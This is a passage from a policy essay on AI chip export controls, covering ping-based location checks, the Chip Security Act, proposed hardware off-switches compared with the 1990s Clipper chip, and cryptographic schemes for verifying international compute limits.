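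Enforcement might also extend to small customers. Banks had to watch for people who split a large deposit into many small ones, and a cloud rule might lead providers to identify everybody to catch a developer who splits a training run across a hundred accounts. The risk seems smaller for AI training than for cash, because the chips need very fast connections. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. If engineers get much better at training across sites, the case for exempting small customers will weaken.

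In 1985 Chaum proposed credentials based on blind signatures, which would let a person prove something about herself without saying who she was. Cloud companies could use such credentials to check small customers. A bank that had already verified a customer could sign a blinded statement that she was not on a sanctions list, and a cloud company could accept it without learning her name. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether any privacy-protecting technology could verify identity. But the 2021 order was meant to help investigators find a hacker after an attack, and an anonymous credential would prevent this unless somebody could reveal the customer's name. That would require a trusted third party, as key escrow did for encryption.

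## Tracking where AI chips are

Chip exporters can check who a buyer is, but a buyer in Malaysia whose paperwork is in order can still ship its servers to China a month later. Since 2025, some members of Congress have wanted exporters to keep verifying where their AI chips are after the sale. Exporters could send inspectors or estimate each chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal.

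### Timing a signal

Ping-based, or delay-based, location verification relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. For example, an American company that sells chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could run a trusted server, called a landmark, about 300 km away in Kuala Lumpur.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number, and starts a clock.
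2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier reply. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 in each direction. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the likely limit is 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since part of the route might not be ordinary fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur and the mainland is farther, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out China under either limit.

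A slow reply proves much less, because signing takes time, routers add delays and cables seldom run straight. Even a chip next door to the landmark might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. The method can show that a chip is near the landmark but never that it is far away, so a late or missing reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

Landmarks also have to be close to chips that are near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, and light makes the round trip in about a millisecond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation, gives the method's accuracy as about 50 miles. To guarantee that, a reply would have to reach the landmark within about half a millisecond, which seems optimistic for most sites. Knowing the country is usually enough for export controls, though.

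Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already made a rudimentary version of location tracking work on Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the upper figure is about the price of 300 H100s.

The method cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they can reply only once they are installed and connected to a network. Owners can try to distort the timing by rerouting the signal, and an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its readings. Avellar and Grunewald would place many landmarks near the countries where smuggling is most likely and register each chip at a specific site. They still rate the method as highly effective, since they ask only that it make evasion more expensive. Nobody has yet tried it on a large scale against smugglers with hundreds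 of millions of dollars at stake.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. The processors in Johor would register the same location whether a local bank or a Chinese laboratory was renting them, so these checks cannot replace identity checks on cloud customers.

Timothy May feared "license plates" on data packets, which would have let governments trace messages to their senders. A chip location check reveals much less. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports tracking, argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data. The owner of a large data centre could hardly keep its address secret anyway. But the same technique would work on a laptop, so ordinary people's privacy depends on the law covering only data-centre chips.

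### Inspections, company statements and registries

The Bureau of Industry and Security already inspects some foreign data centres. Inspectors count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with the bureau's records. But those records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, not what the customer should have now. The bureau requires inventory logs only from data centres it has approved in advance.

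The dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, according to the indictment, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should get the names and credentials of company staff beforehand and check that the machines run. A chip that is switched on can also prove its identity by signing a cryptographic challenge.

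An inspector can avoid travelling by watching over a video link, but the owner might stage the scene or generate the video with AI. To make this harder, the inspector can tell staff which rack to open or have them hold up a code.

Another proposal is for an official to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. A chip that had been moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen would be unlikely to get back in time. If a tenth of a large fleet has gone to China, 30 random requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only one chip in a hundred has gone, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and it takes about 300 requests to reach 95 per cent.

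Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add little to the work data centres already do replacing faulty chips. They cite a study in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of their chips a year, or nine in every 2,000. But 30 requests a year at a site with 2,000 chips would more than triple its replacements. The burden is light only if officials make few requests at each site, and then they will miss small diversions.

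The cheapest option is to accept a company's own statement that all its chips are where they should be. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American prosecutors are investigating over alleged smuggling to China, shows the weakness of this approach. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had looked at all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every chip. Even if Nvidia counted honestly, it was checking on its own customer. Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit again, but in November 2026 it would not say whether it had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

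All these checks work better with a registry, a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and site. In the 1980s international inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the nuclear facilities that the government had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. A chip registry would avoid part of this problem because the manufacturer would supply the first entry, so an owner could not leave a chip off the list, though it could lie about where the chip went next. Keeping the list accurate after a resale would require help from foreign resellers and governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt they would always provide it.

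The table gives their ratings, which are their own judgements.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the data centre | In use for export controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking shipping documents | Low | Little | Largely |
| On-site inspection | High | Considerable | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | Moderate, mainly to install cameras | To some extent |
| Random return requests | High | Moderate | No |
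| Ping-based location verification | High | Little | Not as a standard check |

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk, it would have given companies six months to add location verification to export-controlled chips, and required exporters to tell the bureau if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with one. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May. Its leaders were Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed chips.

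By July 2025, a looser draft of the bill let companies use on-site audits or their own certifications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In June Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress may still change the wording in the final defence bill.

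| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year, if the Commerce Department chooses to include it |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | The department must require suitable ones | The department may require them, up to two years after the study |

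Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress within 210 days which mechanisms it planned to use, and publish draft rules within 270. It could choose periodic audits, ping-based checks or periodic statements from a reliable company that kept the chips under its continuous control. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might accept a statement from a large American cloud company in Norway but demand location signals from a small one in Malaysia.

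The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, to chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, or to factories such as TSMC's that make other firms' designs. The text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a change to a chip's hardware, a remote off-switch, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This provision would leave untouched whatever powers officials have under other export laws, so it is weaker than the explicit ban on off-switches that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes.

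The department could waive the requirements if tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and buyers could get enough untracked foreign chips. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the decision. These conditions are the foreign availability argument that software companies made about encryption, written into law.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more staff at the bureau and cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost to industry, because exporters already need licences for these chips and the office does not count new licence conditions, including tracking, as a new legal burden.

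### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also objected that many data centres keep their machines off outside networks, so their chips could not answer a ping. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives expect tracking to discourage foreign buyers, and that trade groups say it would help Chinese competitors. Others argue that tracking would open a back door, a fear Chinese regulators raised with Nvidia in the summer of 2025.

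The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that offline sites could use audits instead. It calls the demand for testing a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deploying the technology and then complain that nobody has deployed it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification software was "technically feasible to develop".

Foster says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account fits what Nvidia has since done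 in public. Cost does not seem to be the obstacle either. In September the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy helped found concluded that signals were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communications. By early November 2026 Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips if they wanted to be official partners, who get preferential access to new chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out its chips) outside the United States. By then Nvidia was under heavy pressure from Congress because of reports about Huang's relationship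 with a Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspected of spying for China.

Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors, but that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so the software covers less than 2 per cent of one year's output.

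Location checks now seem feasible, at least for Nvidia's recent chips. Critics can still fairly call them untested, because customers who install monitoring software willingly reveal little about how well it works against smugglers.

### Supporters and critics in the AI safety community

The bill's main sponsors want to keep chips from China. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses much the same language, but it also argues that tracking would let the United States export more. The government now has to either block sales to countries where smuggling is common or tolerate the smuggling. If officials could see where the chips were, they could approve more sales to friendly countries.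 The June text includes a request for the Commerce Department to suggest such relaxations. This may help to win votes, but it is an odd argument for people who want the world to build AI more slowly.

Some of those people think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the committee's version asked for "periodic" inspections, because owners who know the date can move chips or bring them back. She also thought the deadlines were far too long. Exporters might not have to use the basic mechanisms until December 2027, and she was not sure people would survive until then. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after the Act passed. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she read the dates correctly. Her objection to the inspections is weaker, because "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits and the Commerce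 Department could insist on them. The department could also act well before its deadlines.

A larger gap is that the requirement would apply when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would apparently not cover chips already abroad unless they changed hands again. Tracking also could not switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

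Rehman also wants the Act to require a registry. The text only allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and she thinks such records could later help to verify a treaty on AI. Avellar and Grunewald likewise see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a future agreement would need. But the Act would leave out an important part of that test because it exempts chips in the United States. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to cover those chips too, and China would be unlikely to trust readings from servers that Nvidia runs.

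## Remote off-switches and the comparison with the Clipper chip

If an exporter discovers that its chips have moved to Shenzhen, it can report them, but the chips keep working. Some researchers therefore want AI chips that stop or slow down unless someone with the right cryptographic key regularly renews their permission to run. Nvidia rejects the idea, and in August 2025 it compared such controls to the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 attempt to build wiretap access into encrypted telephones.

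### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for DES, and AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES models. In return the government promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, learned of the scheme from the *New York Times*.

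The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on 16 April and called the programme voluntary. It left open whether the government would later restrict other encryption, and denied that Americans were entitled to an unbreakable commercial product "as a matter of right". The cypherpunks had reason to worry, because the FBI had written a classified report the year before that argued for banning encryption the police could not read.

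Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA that used 80-bit keys. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES in 1998 would have needed about 435,000 years to try every key. To give the government an easier way to decrypt calls, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field at the start of each one. The field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that call (80 bits), encrypted with a "unit key" unique to that chip, and a checksum (16 bits), a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the field was genuine. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared.

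The factory programmed the unit key into the chip, and the owner could not change it. The government kept a copy in two parts. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two escrow agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury.

1. The police record the call, open the access field with the family key and read the serial number.
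2. They send the serial number to both escrow agents and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap.
3. Each agent sends back its part, and the police combine the two to get the unit key.
4. The unit key decrypts the key for that call, which decrypts both sides of the conversation.

Each part of the key was useless without the other. Suppose a key had only four bits and its parts were 1011 and 0110. Writing 1 in each position where the parts differ and 0 where they match gives the key, 1101. Someone who has only 1011 cannot rule out any of the 16 possible keys.

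With the complete unit key, however, the police could decrypt every call to or from that telephone, according to the National Research Council. The Justice Department promised that its decrypting equipment would stop working for a chip when the legal authority for the wiretap expired, so the privacy of the owner's other calls depended on officials following the rules and the equipment working as promised.

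### Blaze's forged access field

Escrow would not have worked if users could leave out the access field, so a Clipper chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid field. Blaze wanted to know how the chip decided what was valid. The NSA lent him a prototype computer card that used the same escrow system and agreed to let him publish his findings.

The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could check only the access field's checksum, not whether the field contained the right key for the call. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could cheat by testing random strings on his own card until one passed, then sending that one. The receiver's chip would accept it, the two would communicate under Skipjack, and police who opened the field would find random numbers where the serial number and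 key should be.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, calculated that this would take 65,536 tries on average, though it could take several times as many. Each try took 38 thousandths of a second on the prototype, so the average search lasted about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would cut the average to under 45 seconds.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that Blaze's method was far too slow for telephone calls and did not expose anyone's messages. It added that government researchers had known users could defeat the access field if they tried hard enough, and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely buy a different device. That was probably true, but it meant Clipper would catch only people who made no effort to avoid it. The delay mattered much less for email and stored files, and Blaze built a working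 version for file storage that ran the search in the background.

A 32-bit checksum would have made the forgery impractical, because the same card would have needed about five years on average. Blaze also considered a chip that disabled itself after receiving too many false fields, but an enemy could then have destroyed somebody's chip by adding noise to the line.

### Why Clipper failed

*A useful quote/stat to spread* (1994), a message in the cypherpunks' archive, cites a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds said the privacy of phone calls was more important than police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the pollsters told them about it.

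Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with it. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, but these came in four versions, two of them without Clipper, and the Clipper-only version went mainly to the US government. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even if the chip had been sound, because the database of keys would have attracted spies and thieves who wanted to listen to the calls. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing.

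Foreign customers had even less reason to buy telephones whose keys were held in Washington. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and concluded that the software industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, told them that nobody had examined this claim closely, and that other countries might have accepted escrow if they had held the keys themselves. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to the court cases and to public anger about privacy. The interviewees were recalling events from 25 years earlier, and some had reputations to protect, so the ranking of causes is uncertain. But the European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997, which supports the industry's argument.

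According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), the administration was already retreating from Clipper by July 1994 and turning to key escrow in software. That approach became the key recovery that it later demanded in return for easier exports of 56-bit encryption. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the newer schemes and warned of greater costs and weaker security for users. Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and the cypherpunk John Gilmore co-wrote the paper.

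The police seem to have lost less than they feared. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 legal wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that they could usually find the unencrypted messages or the keys on a computer at one end of the conversation.

### AI chips that need permission to run

The AI proposals closest to Clipper would also put a control inside the hardware and give somebody else a key. In the simplest, a chip needs a renewable licence. A security circuit on the chip produces a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns it. The chip checks the signature with a public key built in at the factory, then permits a fixed amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows until it gets another licence.

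The authority can switch the chip off by not renewing its license, without sending it an order. If a server sold to a company in Malaysia turned up in China, its chips would soon be almost worthless, and so would the smugglers' next shipment. The Chip Security Act does not go this far, but the stricter bill that Bill Foster plans for 2027 would.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes several versions. In one from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar technique in server processors, which have features that customers pay to unlock. James Petrie, an engineer who works on such mechanisms, would scatter thousands of small switches across the chip, so that a smuggler could not get round the control by disabling one circuit. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each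 would use 400 million transistors, half a per cent of those in an H100.

Metering would count the operations a chip performs, so that a government could check a developer's report of how much computation a training run had used. The H100 already has counters for operations, power use and traffic between chips, but they are meant to help engineers find faults. The chip's ordinary control software can access them, so a dishonest owner might alter the figures. Ansari thinks the counters could be useful for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies, but not against a hostile government.

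Another proposal would let a small, fixed group of chips exchange data at full speed but limit their links to all other chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 400 for the H800's connections. The group could answer customers' questions with a finished model but would be too small to train a frontier one. The proposal's weakness is that engineers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, linked by the ordinary internet, though the largest models have at least 100 times as many weights.

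The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second, secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and all the chip's instructions and data would pass through it. It could count operations, check licences and enforce more detailed rules, such as stopping a training run that exceeded an agreed size. It could also give outsiders evidence of what the chip had done. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disabled the chip. Blaze's worry about noise on the line applies here too, because a false alarm would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

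Ansari rated how close each proposal was to use in April 2026, working from published research and not from tests.

| Proposal | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Renewable licence or off-switch | Technically plausible, with no working prototype; simpler versions could build on security features that chips already have |
| Tamper-resistant metering | Technically plausible, with no working prototype |
| Limits on linking chips | No clear way to build them into chips; limits on the size of a cluster's outside network would be easier |
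| FlexHEG | Technically plausible, with no working prototype; strong physical protection could take several years |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which would probably be too late if powerful AI arrives this decade.

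A determined owner might be able to break even a finished mechanism. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors to keep data safe from the machine's own operator. A government that had smuggled in 100,000 chips could take hundreds of them apart to look for a weakness. Ansari responds that the hardware need not be impossible to break, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that it was broken. This could work for an agreement under which inspectors visit declared data centres, but not for smuggled chips, which inspectors would never see.

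### The H20 dispute of 2025

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Washington had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise concerns about the H20 whether or not it believed the claims.

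Nvidia denied that there were any back doors, and five days later it responded to Washington as well. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* does not mention China or the H20. It argues against the "pundits and policymakers" who want remote off-switches, saying these "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and the company compared an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

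Nvidia called Clipper a lesson in "everything wrong with built-in backdoors", but part of its account is misleading. It wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. Blaze's flaw let users escape the wiretap, and he and NIST agreed that it did not endanger their messages. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner who fools the licence check. Blaze's flaw is a good reason to doubt that off-switches would work, but not evidence that they would harm law-abiding customers. Nvidia's objection that Clipper created a central point for attackers to exploit is stronger, since Blaze objected to the database of keys for the same reason.

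Nvidia distinguished a switch built into hardware from software that customers choose to install, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. That distinction has become less clear since the company began requiring official partners to use its location software. The software cannot switch off a chip, but a company that needs it to get new chips early has not chosen it entirely freely.

### What the keys would do

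The table sets the proposals beside Clipper. The entries for AI chips are judgements about designs that nobody has finished, except for location checks.

| Mechanism | What it reveals or controls | Who has the secret key | Would the owner notice its use? | What a thief could do with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Content of calls | Two US agencies, half each | Not until after the wiretap | Listen to the telephone's calls |
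| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | The chip | Yes, if the owner monitors the network | Fake that chip's location |
| Renewable licence | Whether the chip runs | Undecided; perhaps a regulator or several governments | Yes, when the chip stops | Keep smuggled chips running |
| Metering | Amount of computation | The chip, if it signs its reports | Probably | Falsify that chip's reports |
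| Limits on linking | Speed between chips | Nobody, if the factory sets the limit | Yes | Nothing |
| FlexHEG | Potentially everything the chip does | Undecided | Only if outsiders can check the design | Depends on the rules it enforces |

A licensing authority would learn that a particular chip had requested permission to keep running, but would not see the customer's data, so it would learn much less than a Clipper key revealed. However, it could stop the owner's work, which Clipper's escrow agents could not do. A hospital whose software runs in a data centre might consider a shutdown worse than a wiretap.

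Whether Nvidia's warning about hackers is right depends on the chip's design. If chips stop only when their licences aren't renewed, a thief with the signing key could issue licences but couldn't stop the authority from renewing them. He could keep smuggled chips running, which would defeat the purpose of the control, but he couldn't shut down a hospital's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to keep the authority offline until the existing licences ran out. Licences that last for months would make such an attack harder, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer. A chip that obeyed a remote command to stop would be as dangerous as Nvidia says, because anybody who stole the key could send the command to every chip at once.

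Dividing the key among several holders also works differently for chips. Clipper's two agents protected the caller because both had to cooperate before anybody could listen. With a chip licence, the owner is harmed when somebody refuses to sign. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can stop the chips. If one signature is enough, a friendly government can keep smuggled chips working. Requiring a majority is a compromise, which Petrie and his colleagues suggest as one option. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a weekly signature that would renew every chip or none, so that nobody could single out one owner.

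Secrecy was a large part of the objection to Clipper. Everyone knew the chip had a back door, but only a few experts with security clearances could examine Skipjack, and the police did not tell people when they used their keys. The owner of a licensed chip would notice when it stopped, but could not be sure that a secret design did nothing else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites the long-standing suspicion that the NSA weakened DES and a later standard for generating random numbers. It warns that a deliberate flaw in the licensing part of a FlexHEG could let one bloc of countries restrict another's chips, which is close to what the Chinese regulator alleged about the H20.

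Suggested safeguards include publishing the design, having rival countries develop it together, or using two security processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip does anything. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with and inspectors tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The NSA designed Clipper alone, so it had none of these safeguards. The safeguards would also be slow to arrange, and a country that only wanted to stop smuggling would be tempted to do without them.

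Clipper was also voluntary, whereas a licence requirement on exported chips would not be. That makes the AI proposals more coercive but more likely to work. People who disliked Clipper could download PGP instead, but developers who dislike off-switches need physical chips, and will struggle to buy enough from Huawei to replace H100s. Off-switches may still deter foreign buyers, as the software companies predicted in the 1990s, and in the longer run an American off-switch would make chips from other countries more attractive.

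Location checks have little in common with Clipper, because the exporter learns where a chip is but gains no power over it. Limits on linking chips are more like the old 40-bit limit on encryption keys, since they make the exported product worse without giving anyone access to it. Metering reveals only a total, though the owner might prefer to keep that private. A renewable licence resembles Clipper in how it distributes power, because the owner has to trust whoever has the key and cannot change it. FlexHEG comes closest, since its security processor would handle the owner's data as well as control the chip. If one government designed it in secret and controlled its licences, the comparison with Clipper would be fair, and might even understate the problem, since Clipper could not disable the telephone.

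## Using cryptography to prove that compute limits are kept

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre could count 100,000 chips, but she could not tell by looking whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The developer could show her by opening its computers to her, but it would refuse because she could copy its weights, training data and code. It needs to show that it kept to the limit without revealing anything else.

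Cryptographers already have tools for this. A hash function turns a file into a string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. If the developer hands over the hash of its weights today, it cannot pass off different weights as the originals next year. The inspector learns nothing useful about the weights from this hash, which cryptographers call a commitment. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about the committed weights without disclosing them. Timothy May expected such proofs, along with tamper-proof boxes, to help people keep their business from governments. A developer could use them to prove one fact to a government while keeping its other secrets.

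But a proof covers only the work that a developer declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. Cryptography helps much more with declared work.

### Hashed snapshots and re-computation

The most detailed early scheme is in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. The scheme relies on changes to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip.

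1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the owner cannot alter it. The developer keeps the snapshot itself.
2. The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run: the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these.
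3. The inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. A cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world, repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each ends roughly where the transcript says.
5. The same cluster checks whether the run broke the limit and reports the answer.

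The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them could load a harmless model just beforehand. One chip's share of the weights is enough to identify a run, since practically no other run would produce the same millions or billions of numbers.

Chips make tiny rounding differences, so the same training run never produces exactly the same weights twice. Inspectors must therefore accept a near match, which is the test's weak point because it leaves room for forgery. Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of the re-running test, designed to show who owns a model. A developer evading a treaty would be a more dangerous forger, because it would know the true transcript and might be willing to use twice the computing power to hide a forbidden run.

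Shavit suggests making developers start each run from weights generated by a known procedure, so that they cannot present one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to their training data in advance, but this does not suit reinforcement learning, which they now use heavily and in which a model produces much of its own training data during the run. Shavit left a provably secure test to later researchers, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated this kind of proof as needing research and development.

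Nobody has measured the overhead of the whole scheme. The developer would lose some time to snapshots and would have to store many copies of the weights, each of which may take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1 per cent increase in the cost of computing much more readily than a 20 per cent increase. Both sides would also have to trust the firmware, the company that signed it and the shared cluster. The scheme would not cover chips without the necessary security features, or some chips doing other work, because firmware cannot easily distinguish a climate simulation from a neural network.

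### How many chips to inspect

Random checks can catch forbidden training just as they can catch smuggling. If 1 per cent of a developer's chips were used in a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

This number hardly depends on how many chips the developer owns, so 300 checks work about as well for 3 million chips as for 30,000. Smaller-scale cheating is harder to catch, and inspectors would need some 3,000 checks to find a tenth of a per cent with about the same confidence.

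On a large site, 1 per cent of the chips is enough to matter. If a developer had a million H100s, 10,000 of them running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days. Inspectors who drew a new sample every month would have three chances to catch the developer before the run finished, and the developer would escape all three about once in 8,000 attempts. Shavit's random snapshots make detection slightly less likely, because a chip used in the run has a 5 per cent chance of going a month without a snapshot if they occur every ten days on average.

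Shavit also calculated how many inspectors the whole world would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10^25 operations within a month. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number needed would double with twice as many chips and fall to a tenth if the limit were 10^26 operations.

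All this assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips. A random sample from the list will never include a chip that the owner has kept off it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs in 2023 because they were far too slow for large training runs. They are still attractive because they need no special chips or shared cluster.

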